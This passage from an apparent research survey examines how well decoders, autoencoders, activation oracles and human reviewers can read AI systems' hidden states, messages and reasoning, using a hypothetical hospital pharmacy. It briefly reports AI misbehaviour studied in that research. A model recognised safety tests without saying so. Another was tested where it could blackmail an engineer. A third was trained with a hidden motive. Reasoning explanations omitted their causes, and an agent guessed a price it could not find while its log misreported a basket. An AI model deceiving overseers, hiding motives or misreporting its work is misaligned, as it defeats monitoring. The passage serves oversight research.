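This took between about 2,000 and 18,000 times more computing, for small image networks of the kind used in verification contests. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verification can't yet handle state-of-the-art models. It therefore can't yet be used on agents built on large language models, although it may work on the small networks in many referential games.

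Proving that outputs match also doesn't show which explanation is right. Hadad and colleagues give a toy network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, whose output always equals x₂. One circuit reads x₂ directly. Another computes x₁ and whether x₁ and x₂ differ, then recovers x₂ from those two values. Both match the network on every possible input, but they describe different computations. Similarly, two dictionaries could both predict a robot's every reaction but give its messages different meanings.

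### Proofs about stability

Circuits also change with the examples that researchers use to find them. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, prove something about that dependence. Their method takes any procedure for finding circuits and does the following:

1. It deletes each example from the dataset at random, with a probability of 60% in the main image experiments.
2. It runs the procedure on what remains, and repeats this 1,000 times.
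3. It keeps a component that appears in more than 95% of the runs and rejects one that is absent from more than 95%.
4. It abstains on everything else and leaves those components out of the circuit.

The method guarantees, with 99.9% confidence, that each decision to keep or reject a component would stay the same if someone added, removed or replaced up to r examples. The settings above gave r = 1, and larger datasets with other settings gave r = 59. Reusing calculations between runs kept the total time to about 2.4 times that of a single run. The method worked on image models such as ResNet-101 and on GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, so it scales much better than verification.

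The certificates guarantee that a circuit is stable, not that it is faithful on any given input. The accuracy figures don't establish faithfulness either. On ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult photographs, the certified circuits recognised their own class 94% of the time, compared with 60% for ordinary circuits and 7% for the full network. A faithful description of a network should fail where the network fails, so a circuit that beats the full network by 87 points does not describe what the network does on those photographs, although the researchers present the result as a sign that the circuits capture the concept better. The researchers also tested each circuit only on pictures of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that always answered "crocodile" would score 100%.

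It would be useful for a decoder to be able to abstain. The pharmacy could build its dictionary 1,000 times from random parts of the log, keep only the entries that appear in more than 95% of the versions, and show "unknown message" for everything else. With a deletion rate of 60%, an entry based on k examples loses all of them with probability 0.6ᵏ, so it needs at least 6 examples to pass the 95% threshold. A log with 10 hazard reports spread over many drugs and wards would yield few entries that qualify.

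Most hazard reports would then reach the supervisor as unknown messages. That is safer than a confident wrong translation if unknown messages are rare enough for someone to check each one. If the robots often use new strings for routine matters, the supervisor will soon stop checking. A consistently wrong dictionary would also pass the vote, because a mistaken judge makes the same mistake in all 1,000 versions.

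### The region that the tester chooses

The proofs of Hadad and colleagues cover a whole region of inputs, the rare ones as firmly as the common ones, which no test on samples can do. For a small sending network, the staff might prove, without first collecting thousands of hazard reports, that every temperature reading between 8 and 40 degrees, at any battery level, produces a message from a fixed set of warnings.

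They would have to choose the region in terms of what the robots sense, because temperatures and distances vary continuously and any reading has others close to it. Symbols don't work this way, since symbol 13 is no closer in meaning to symbol 12 than symbol 50 is. Proofs about the receiver would therefore have to cover each message separately. That is possible for a vocabulary of 100 single symbols, but the six-symbol messages of Levy and colleagues allow about 69 billion strings.

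The tolerance δ has no link to harm. It limits the difference between two sets of numbers, and a small difference could make a robot carry on instead of stopping. The staff would have to derive δ from the gap between those two actions, and δ might need to be much smaller for a leaking chemotherapy drug than for a blocked corridor.

A proof also does not hold outside the region it covers. During a fire alarm, smoke and stranded lifts would produce readings that nobody had included in that region. But unlike a set of test messages, a certified region has a definite boundary. A monitor could check each robot's readings against that boundary and stop the robot, or call the supervisor, as soon as they crossed it.

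## Programs that translate a model's hidden states into English

A supervisor who stops a robot at the edge of its certified region still doesn't know what the robot was reporting. If the robots exchange hidden-state messages, the supervisor can't look up symbols, because the messages are lists of numbers. In May 2026, researchers at the AI company Anthropic published a method that turns such numbers into English paragraphs. They built it to read the internal states of a single model, not messages between agents, but anyone using a decoder for hidden-state messages would have the same problem of knowing when a fluent paragraph is wrong.

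### A round trip through text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the network passes a list of numbers to the next layer. This list is a hidden state, which many researchers call an activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use three copies of one language model:

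1. The target processes a text, and the researchers record its hidden state h at one token, from a layer in the middle or later part of the network.
2. The verbalizer receives h in place of one word of its prompt and writes an explanation z of fewer than 500 tokens.
3. The reconstructor receives only z and produces AR(z), an estimate of h.

Training adjusts the verbalizer and the reconstructor together to minimise the mean squared error

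loss = E[ ‖h − AR(z)‖² ]

where E averages over hidden states from a large collection of text and over the explanations the verbalizer writes for them. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, which makes explanations with smaller errors more likely. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − loss / E[ ‖h − h̄‖² ]

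where h̄ is the average hidden state. A reconstructor that always guessed h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The autoencoders in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The loss doesn't require z to be true, or even to be English. Like the sender and receiver in a referential game, the verbalizer and the reconstructor could settle on a private code. In early experiments, some runs drifted into garbled text while the FVE kept rising. To prevent this, the researchers first train both copies on summaries from another model, Claude Opus 4.5, which they ask to imagine what a language model would be "thinking" at the point where a text breaks off. This first stage gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and a penalty in later training helps to keep the text readable. The researchers acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases.

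Like decoding accuracy, the FVE is an average that rare cases hardly affect. Suppose an autoencoder has an FVE of 0.8, and 0.1% of the states belong to robots reporting hazards. If the explanations of those states became so bad that the reconstructor did no better than guessing the average state, the FVE would fall to 0.7992, assuming hazard states vary as much as the others.

### How the developers checked the texts

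Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the explanations in several ways that don't depend on the loss. They built five tests in which they knew in advance what information a state should contain, and scored whether the explanations recovered it. Scores improved during training for all three Claude models, but sometimes only slightly. On a classification test, the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86%. The researchers suggest that gains may be small because the chosen state lacks the information, the test is noisy, or the information is hard to put into words.

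One test for a private code was to alter the explanations before giving them to the reconstructor. Paraphrasing, shuffling the bullet points and translating the text into French each lowered the FVE only a little, and the gap didn't widen during training. The reconstructor therefore relies mostly on the text's meaning, not its exact wording. But a good paraphrase also preserves any false statement in the text. If the verbalizer always wrote "drawer 12" for a state about a leak, and the reconstructor had learned this, the paraphrase would still contain "drawer 12" and the code would still work.

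Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found codes of this kind in small artificial set-ups where a program could compute the true content of every state. In all five standard training runs, the reconstructor came to depend on false wording. Replacing it with an independently trained reconstructor made that dependence collapse, while the dependence on true claims remained. Because these were toy models, the result shows that such codes can arise, but not that they are common. The same swap would be a sensible test for any decoder trained with a reconstructor.

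The developers also tested whether the explanations were connected to what the target did next. They had Opus 4.6 complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Its second line normally ended in "rabbit", and the explanation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the explanation, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the target's hidden state. This changed the rhyme about half the time.

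Adding a "mouse" direction might make a model write about mice regardless of what it had planned, so getting it to do so is weak evidence that the original explanation was true. A second experiment is less open to this objection. A system prompt indicated that even numbers earned a reward, and Opus 4.6 gave even numbers to a user who had asked for an odd one. When the researchers replaced "reward" with "penalty" in the explanation and steered the model using the same method, odd numbers became much more common. But the set-up was fragile, and they couldn't reproduce the original behaviour through Anthropic's public interface.

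Anthropic also used the method to audit models before release. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The explanations referred to the user's supposed native language long before the model switched to it. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples, and they found some in which the question had been translated into English but the answer had not.

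In another audit, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand. Attribution graphs, a separate technique that estimates how internal features influence an output, supported this. In both audits, the independent evidence is the main reason to believe the explanation. Successful cases like these also don't show how often explanations mislead investigators.

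### Confabulation

The explanation of the couplet included a quotation about wearing a white jacket that appears nowhere in the prompt. To study these confabulations, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extract checkable claims from explanations of ordinary texts and check each one against the text. The share of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly flat throughout training, even though the FVE and the scores on the five tests rose. Higher scores therefore did not mean that individual claims had become more reliable.

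Claims about themes were true more often than claims about specifics. For example, the explanation of a text about Korean historical records got the subject right but included a source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that wasn't in the text. False claims usually had some connection to the context, which makes them harder to notice.

When the researchers ran the verbalizer on the last ten tokens of a text, claims that appeared at several tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a single true claim also worsened the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, but the results varied so much between texts that the change in reconstruction is only weak evidence of whether a particular claim is true.

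Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that the company's researchers read the autoencoders' explanations for themes instead of single claims. They also try to confirm findings with independent methods before fully trusting them.

Trusting repeated themes over specifics is sound advice for an audit, but a pharmacy supervisor has to act on the specifics. If the theme of a hazard report is "a problem with a drawer", the supervisor still needs details such as the drug and the drawer number. Important details may also not be repeated often. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested autoencoders on versions of the open model Qwen3-8B that other researchers had trained to keep a word secret. The explanations mentioned the secret word far more often at the start of the model's reply than anywhere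 else, so a reader who trusted only repeated claims might have dismissed it.

All these checks cover claims about the input text, which anyone can verify by reading the text. No one can look up whether a claim about the model's plans or suspicions is true, so the rate of confabulation in those claims is unknown.

### Why one false claim barely changes the score

In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) tested how much a single false claim in an explanation worsens the reconstruction of a hidden state, using a released autoencoder for the open model Qwen2.5-7B. A state's own explanation led to a better reconstruction than an explanation of a state from another conversation in all 320 comparisons. Another model then edited the explanation to make one claim false, for example by changing "trademark" to "copyright" in an explanation of a conversation about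 trademark compliance. The original explanation led to a better reconstruction than the edited one only 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 points, where guessing would give 50%.

The angle between the reconstruction and the true state shows why. The reconstruction from an unedited explanation already missed the state by 22 degrees on average. Making one claim false increased the miss by 0.06 degrees, while substituting the explanation of a different conversation increased it by 23.86 degrees. For two lists of numbers scaled to length 1, the squared error at angle θ is

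‖h − AR(z)‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ

On these averages, the wrong conversation makes the squared error about four times as large, while the false claim raises it by only about 0.5%. Training to minimise the error therefore strongly favours getting the subject right but barely favours correcting one detail. A light paraphrase that kept every claim true increased the angular error by 1.78 degrees, about thirty times as much as the false claim did.

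This evidence comes from one autoencoder and only 35 conversations, and the 95% interval for the 60.2% includes chance. The test was also generous in one respect, because the reconstructor compared each explanation with the true state, which no supervisor could do. A reader could check every false claim against the conversation, so the test doesn't measure how well the method handles claims about a model's plans.

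Dingeto reached a similar conclusion by changing 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, in explanations from another released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. The explanations scored 0.84 for reconstruction, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only about 2% of the claims made a detectable difference to the reconstruction. The 2% is a lower bound, because in a control the test detected a topic known to be in the state only 28% of the time. If it misses specific claims at the same rate, the true figure is closer to 7%.

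Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that good reconstruction shows only that a text contains enough information to identify a state, not that it describes the state correctly. This is the same distinction as between plausible and faithful explanations. In Denamganaï's trademark example, a text can be wrong about the legal question in a conversation and still identify the conversation almost perfectly.

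More training doesn't necessarily help. Bazzani and Mossing tracked several test scores over 500 rounds of training. All of them rose steeply in the first 100 rounds, but then some declined while the reconstruction kept improving. The declining scores included how often the explanations named a plausible method behind a mathematical answer and how accurately they identified the period in which a passage was written. The researchers suggest that training may replace facts useful to an auditor with facts more useful for reconstruction.

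They also tried rewarding true claims directly, with another model as the judge. When they used this reward throughout training, false claims became rarer, apparently because the explanations became vaguer. An explanation that had placed a Korean language event at the wrong university now described an "academic event" involving Korean language or culture. Using the reward only briefly, at the end of training, made checkable claims more accurate with little loss of detail. In the pharmacy, a decoder trained too hard to avoid false claims might translate every hazard report as "a robot has noticed a problem", which is true but doesn't tell the supervisor where to go.

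Dingeto's remedy is to train the target model itself so that a simple classifier can read chosen facts from its hidden states. On a small language model, a separately trained classifier then scored a true claim about those facts above a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% without the extra training. The pharmacy's designers could require that the drug and the drawer be readable from the robots' hidden states. This would help only with facts the designers had thought to include.

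### Do the texts contain anything new?

Some critics doubt that such texts convey privileged information, meaning facts about a model that a reader couldn't work out from its input. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tested earlier programs that described hidden states. As a control, it gave the describing model the original input text instead of the hidden state. On some tasks, the descriptions seemed to add nothing to what the model could get from the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that a language model with the full input would probably do well on all five of their tests too.

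Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's author. The model did better with explanations of its own hidden states than with the text under almost all of the 32 wordings of the question they tried. The states evidently contained information that the model didn't give when asked. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better with the text alone than Qwen3-8B did with the explanations, so a good enough reader didn't need the hidden states.

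The critics' control doesn't transfer directly to a pharmacy supervisor, who has no English text to read instead. The decoder may write "lift 2 free" for almost any message from that lift because that is what robots usually report. Giving the decoder a message from a different situation would test this. If the translation barely changes, the decoder is relying on typical reports rather than on the message.

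The developers' main evidence for privileged information is that the explanations show when a model has recognised a safety test without writing so. Anthropic reports that in a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the explanations showed signs of this recognition 16% of the time, although Claude never mentioned it. The figure was 26% on a popular coding benchmark and under 1% on real conversations from users who had agreed to share them. The measured rate also moved in the expected direction when the researchers altered the model's internal representation of being tested, and it tended to fall when they made the test prompts more realistic. These checks support comparing rates between conditions, but the researchers caution that a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model thinks it is in a test 20% of the time.

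The method also missed suspicions that the model had put into words. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, its suspicion that it was being tested appeared more often in its replies than in the explanations. The researchers had sampled 50 tokens from replies several thousand tokens long. If the relevant passage is 25 tokens in a reply of 5,000, a sample of 50 has only a 22% chance of including any of it. Even explanations of tokens next to the written suspicion didn't mention it, so sampling was not the only cause.

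Explaining every token would avoid the sampling problem, but each explanation can be up to 500 tokens long, which makes this impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the hidden states over a stretch of text and explaining the average. Explanations of wider stretches revealed a secret word less often, because the word was mostly detectable at one position. Averaging helped to find values that a model had made up, because the signs were spread over several tokens, but only until the stretch became wider than the made-up value.

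A search for rare events can also raise more false alarms than there are real events. The search for made-up values raised a false alarm on about 1% of transcripts that had none. At that rate, the pharmacy's 10,000 messages would produce about 100 false alarms, compared with at most 10 real hazards.

The developers respond to these doubts by saying that the explanations generate hypotheses, which investigators then check by other means. They tested this with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An AI agent acted as the auditor and tried to find the motive. It succeeded 12% to 15% of the time when it had the explanations but no access to the training data that had implanted the motive. Without the explanations, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability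 tools.

For an investigator, winning at least four times as often is a substantial gain, because a wrong lead wastes only the time it takes to check. But the auditor still failed more than 85% of the time, so finding nothing is weak evidence that nothing is there. A supervisor, by contrast, has to decide within minutes what to do about a translation that mentions a chemotherapy leak, and if they rely on the tool, they may have no other evidence to check it against.

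### Activation oracles and their confidence

Each explanation would be more useful if it came with a reliable indication of how likely it was to be right. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, looked for one in a related kind of decoder. An activation oracle, which Karvonen and colleagues introduced in December 2025, is a language model that answers questions about another model's hidden states. Its developers trained it on about a million examples that paired hidden states with the desired answers, whereas the autoencoder's main training uses no labelled answers. To give the oracle a state h, the software adds it to the oracle's own state r at an early layer:

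new state = r + s ‖r‖ × h / ‖h‖

The strength s is normally 1. Dividing h by ‖h‖ and multiplying by ‖r‖ keeps its direction but gives it the same length as the oracle's own vector r.

Torrielli and colleagues tested four oracles on models trained to give hints about a secret word without ever writing it. There were 20 possible words, and without the hidden states an oracle could be right at most 5% of the time. The oracles were right 17% to 65% of the time, depending on the oracle and the method, so they were getting information from the hidden states that the text did not contain.

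The researchers compared several ways of estimating confidence. The simplest was to ask the oracle for a number from 0 to 100, which turned out to be useless. Another measured how often the oracle gave the same answer:

1. They put the same question to the oracle 20 times, with some randomness in its replies.
2. They reduced each reply to a single word.
3. They took the most frequent word as the answer, and its share of the 20 replies as the confidence.

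If 15 of the 20 replies are "blue", the answer is "blue" with a confidence of 75%. A confidence score is calibrated if answers with 75% confidence are right 75% of the time. To measure this, the researchers sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence and computed

calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the group) × | accuracy in the group − mean confidence in the group |

A method that gave every answer the same confidence, equal to the oracle's overall accuracy, would have a calibration error of zero but wouldn't help anyone choose which answers to trust. They therefore also measured separation, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random confidence scores would give a separation of 0.5.

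| Oracle | Right answers, by agreement | Calibration error, agreement | Calibration error, stated number | Separation, agreement | Separation, stated number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40.2% | 0.057 | 0.582 | 0.83 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 22.5% | 0.147 | 0.753 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.9% | 0.177 | 0.783 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 42.9% | 0.134 | 0.562 | 0.89 | 0.53 |

Agreement helped identify which answers were right, although its percentages were off by 6 to 18 points on average. Adjusting the amount of randomness reduced the error further, and five secret words with known answers were enough to choose a good setting.

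When the auditor could list the 20 possible words, having the oracle score each one worked better. Accuracy rose to between 53% and 65%, and the most confident half of the answers were right at least 90% of the time. The pharmacy could do the same with a list of known hazards, but the method always picks something from the list, so it would misidentify an unlisted hazard as a listed one.

The calibration error is also an average. If hazard reports are 0.1% of the traffic, they can change it by at most about 0.001, even if the decoder is completely confident and wrong about every one. Calibration on familiar cases may also not carry over to new ones. The researchers fitted four standard corrections to the Qwen3-8B oracle's confidence scores using half of the secret words and tested them on the other half. Three of the corrections increased the agreement method's calibration error from 0.061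 to about 0.094, although the simplest one reduced it to 0.033. All four reduced the error when the fitting and test data contained the same words.

### Withholding a doubtful gloss

A decoder with a confidence score can show "unknown message" instead of a gloss whenever the score is below a chosen threshold. Torrielli and colleagues describe such a filter, by Bauer and colleagues, which reduces false answers from oracles by keeping only those on which enough samples agree. Raising the threshold usually makes the remaining glosses more accurate but reduces coverage, the share of messages that get a gloss.

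Suppose that the pharmacy's decoder reads each message 20 times and shows the most common gloss only if enough of the readings agree. These invented figures cover its 10,000 test messages, of which 10 are hazard reports:

| Readings that must agree | Glosses shown | Wrong glosses | Accuracy of glosses shown | Hazard reports shown | Hazard reports shown correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 10,000 | 200 | 98.0% | 10 | 4 |
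| 10 of 20 | 9,500 | 95 | 99.0% | 7 | 4 |
| 18 of 20 | 8,000 | 16 | 99.8% | 4 | 2 |

At the strictest threshold, 99.8% of the glosses on the supervisor's screen are accurate, but half of the hazard reports shown are still wrong. A consistent mistake passes the threshold, just as it passes the vote among 1,000 versions of a dictionary.

Abstaining still helps in this example. Without a threshold, the decoder misreads six of the ten hazard reports, and with the strictest threshold it misreads two. It now marks the other four as unknown, along with two it would have read correctly, so those six hazards will be found only if someone investigates the unknown messages.

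Ten hazard reports are too few for setting the threshold, so the staff would need staged reports here too. Some of these should describe hazards missing from the decoder's training log, because its confidence is least likely to be calibrated on those.

The strictest threshold withholds 2,000 messages in four weeks, or about three an hour. Only 6 of them are hazard reports, so the supervisor would have to check about 330 harmless messages for every hazard report.

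## Studies of human readers: experts, lay users and reviewers with tools

A supervisor who has to check 330 harmless messages for every hazard report needs time, knowledge and some way of finding out what a message meant. People have these in very different amounts, so the claim that "a human can understand the messages" is incomplete until someone says which human. The pharmacy has three candidates:

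| Reader | What they know | Time for one message | What they may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| An expert who knows the system, such as an engineer who trained the robots | How the robots learned the code and how the decoder works | Hours or days | Swap messages in a simulator, inspect the networks, retrain the decoder |
| A lay user whom the system affects, such as a patient | Their own case, such as an allergy, and nothing about the code | A few minutes, often after the event | Ask for a reason, object, refuse the medicine |
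| A reviewer with tools, such as the supervisor | The hospital's routines, and little about the code | Seconds or minutes | Read glosses and summaries, search the log, ask another model, stop a robot |

The groups differ in what they can see as much as in their training. An engineer who covers a night shift and sees only the glosses on the screen counts as a reviewer with tools, regardless of their degree.

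### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) names three levels of testing whether an explanation helps people: with the people it is meant for, with people who are easier to recruit, or without human participants.

In an application-grounded evaluation, real users do the real task. For example, pharmacy supervisors would read glosses on shift, and researchers would count how many planted hazards the supervisors acted on. A good baseline is how well a human-written explanation helps another person do the same job.

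In a human-grounded evaluation, lay people do a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. Carmeli and colleagues ran this kind of test when they had 15 people match one-word descriptions to flags. These tests are cheaper, and they suit general questions, such as which format people understand best under time pressure.

A functionally-grounded evaluation uses a formal score, rather than human subjects, as a proxy for the quality of an explanation. BLEU and model listeners are proxies of this kind for glosses. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend this approach mainly for kinds of explanation that experiments on people have already validated, for methods that are still immature, and for cases where a human experiment would be unethical. Most decoding research used proxies without first running experiments on people. Immaturity justifies this for a new decoder, but not for one that a hospital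 is about to start using.

The first level is also the rarest. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of ways to explain language models, attributed this to the time such studies take and to how specific each application is. Most newer studies of readers are at the second level.

Doshi-Velez and Kim also distinguish uncertainty from incompleteness. Engineers can quantify the uncertainty in an estimate of a missile's position, but nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail. They think people need explanations in the second kind of case. In the pharmacy, a rare leak is mostly a problem of uncertainty, and the fire alarm is a problem of incompleteness. Human readers are therefore most valuable in situations that nobody prepared for, but studies can only test them on situations designed in advance.

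### Reading a model's reasoning in plain English

Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. The steps are in ordinary English and need no decoder, so they ought to be an easy case for human readers. In a survey of nine experienced users for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), eight said they reviewed such text sometimes or often.

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which steps a model relied on:

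1. They had two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, solve 15 school arithmetic problems.
2. They deleted one earlier sentence at a time from the reasoning and had the model rewrite a later "target" sentence, with all randomness switched off.
3. They counted the deleted sentence as a cause if the meaning of the target clearly changed. Another language model judged this, and the researchers checked 200 of its judgments by hand.
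4. They showed people the reasoning up to the target, marked four earlier sentences, and asked which one was the cause. They also showed how the target would have begun without it.

Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 of these questions each. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. People with a background in science or engineering scored 28% and the others 30%. Neither familiarity with reasoning text nor spending longer on a question made a difference. The most popular answer was right on only 40% of the questions (42% in the abstract). Only the model that had written the text made a difference, with readers scoring 38% on DeepSeek-R1 and 21% on Qwen-3.

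In one problem, about a man called James who runs 60-metre sprints, the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", because removing that sentence changed what the model wrote at that point. A reader who picks the more obvious answer, the earlier sentence that gives the distance, may still follow the arithmetic perfectly. The 29% therefore shows that people can't tell by reading which parts of the text the model's next step depended on, not that they misunderstand what the text says. An account they find plausible may not be a faithful one.

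The researchers also conclude that exceptional ability or expertise gives no advantage, which goes further than their data. Having a science degree doesn't mean knowing how these models work, and no participant could run the model. The researchers themselves knew the right answers only because they had deleted sentences and rerun the model. An expert's advantage may come from being able to run such tests, and may disappear when the expert has only the text.

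A model's explanation can omit what caused its answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted text into models' reasoning, which changed the answers, and then asked the models to explain the change. With the most extreme inserted hints, more than 90% of the explanations didn't acknowledge the inserted text, so a person reading only those explanations couldn't tell that it had affected the answer.

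People have trouble noticing missing information even when they have the rest of the text. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants read chains of reasoning with different kinds of planted error, and omissions were the hardest to detect. Participants who missed an error trusted the answer about as much as they trusted answers whose reasoning had no error. A gloss that mentions "a robot carrying a box" but not the leak contains this kind of omission.

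### Explanations and misplaced trust

The pharmacy supervisor can't check most glosses directly, so the closest comparison is with people who judge answers they can't work out themselves. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, recruited high-school graduates and showed each of them eight hard problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with an AI's answer to each. Half of the answers were wrong. The participants earned a bonus for every correct judgment. They were split into five groups of 25, and each group saw a different kind of explanation:

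| What participants saw besides the problem | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judgments correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Another model's summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

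Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't quite support this. People who saw the full reasoning made just as many correct judgments as those who saw the arguments, and the summaries also raised acceptance of right answers while lowering acceptance of wrong ones. The choice of format depends on which mistake is worse. For a gloss that might hide a leak, accepting a false reading is much worse than doubting a true one, so the pharmacy should prefer the arguments for and against. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the standard error of a difference between two groups is about 7 points, nearly as large as the arguments' 7.3-point advantage over showing the answer alone.

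The helpfulness ratings are more worrying. Participants said 83% of the time that the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the full reasoning. But a different model had written the argument afterwards, so it could not have been a record of how the first model reached the answer. If the pharmacy chose its decoder by asking supervisors which glosses they found helpful, it might well choose the decoder with the most persuasive glosses.

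The study also roughly compares readers who know the subject with readers who don't. Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew the solution. Those who did were right 80% of the time with no explanation. Those who couldn't solve the problem were right 47% of the time with the answer alone, and 57% to 59% of the time with the full reasoning, a summary, or arguments on both sides. Some of these subgroups are tiny (one accuracy of 61.5% would match 8 correct judgments out of 13), but the pattern makes sense. Knowledge helped most when people could use it to check the answer without relying on the explanation. For example, a pharmacist who knows that the hospital never keeps insulin in drawer 12 can reject an explanation that places it there, however fluent it is.

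### Formats that people like and formats that work

The layout of an explanation matters too. For *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) recruited 50 people in university classes and showed them solutions by the same model in six formats. The researchers had planted a single error in some of the solutions and checked each one by hand. Participants had to say whether there was an error and where.

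| Format | Favourite of | False alarms on sound solutions | Planted errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer without reasoning | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain step-by-step text | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Majority vote of several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template, then solution | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

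The most popular format produced more than twice as many false alarms as plain text, and participants found far fewer errors in it. More participants said errors were easiest to locate in the series of smaller problems than in any other format, although it produced the most false alarms.

The sample is small for these comparisons. Each person judged one solution per format, so no format got more than 50 judgments, and the gap between 7.7% and 20.8% comes to about three extra false alarms. Lim and colleagues also planted errors in the factual questions for only two formats, the smaller problems and the template, so the formats' figures for located errors don't cover the same material.

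If the rates carried over to the pharmacy, most of the supervisor's flags would be false alarms. Out of 10,000 messages with 200 misreadings, a supervisor who performed as people did on plain text would find 191 misreadings and raise about 755 false alarms, so one flag in five would be real. With the rates for the series of smaller problems, it would be one in twelve. The rates would probably differ in the pharmacy, though, because people who know that a study contains planted errors look for them, and a supervisor who meets a misread hazard report once in several weeks may not.

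Better displays can still help people follow a model's reasoning. In *ReTrace*, Felder and Miller (2025) built two kinds of interactive diagram of that reasoning. In a controlled study, both helped people understand it more accurately, and with less perceived effort, than the raw text did. This is good evidence that a tool can help people understand a long text, but a clearer diagram of the text can't show whether the text accurately describes the model.

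### Overseeing an agent that uses a computer

The paper closest to the supervisor's job is *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026). It examines Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research agent system that operates a web browser, runs code and handles files for a user. The system shows the user a plan, a description of every action, summaries and screenshots. The researchers ran three studies with 12 people each, all employees of a large technology firm who had some experience with agents.

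In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could step in at any time. Among the attempts that reached a result, the outcome was wrong in 1 of 9 for putting a pizza in an online basket, 5 of 10 for listing a website's tuna appetisers, and 10 of 12 for working out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent guessed the price of a child's ticket because it couldn't find it. Three participants noticed, but none got the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the log, which listed three items in the basket when there were two.

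That last error is a small example of a false gloss. The user relied on the sentence about the basket even though the basket itself was on the screen.

The second study tested three ways to summarise a finished task. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a short text linked its claims to screenshots, and a "specification" listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. The researchers prepared all three by hand. Participants recognised wrong results 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. The tasks differed between designs, so these figures give only a rough ranking. Participants who accepted wrong results often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart shows little except the process. However, participants also felt lost when a summary had no connection to the process, and they took longest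 with the specification.

For the third study, the researchers built one interface from the best parts, with a checklist of requirements, a list of assumptions, and links from both to the evidence in the log. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished tasks, four with the original log and four with the new interface. Half of the results were wrong. The paper reports percentages and averages, from which the counts below follow:

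| | Original log | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) |
| Wrong results accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Right results rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to reject a wrong result | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong result (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a right result (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

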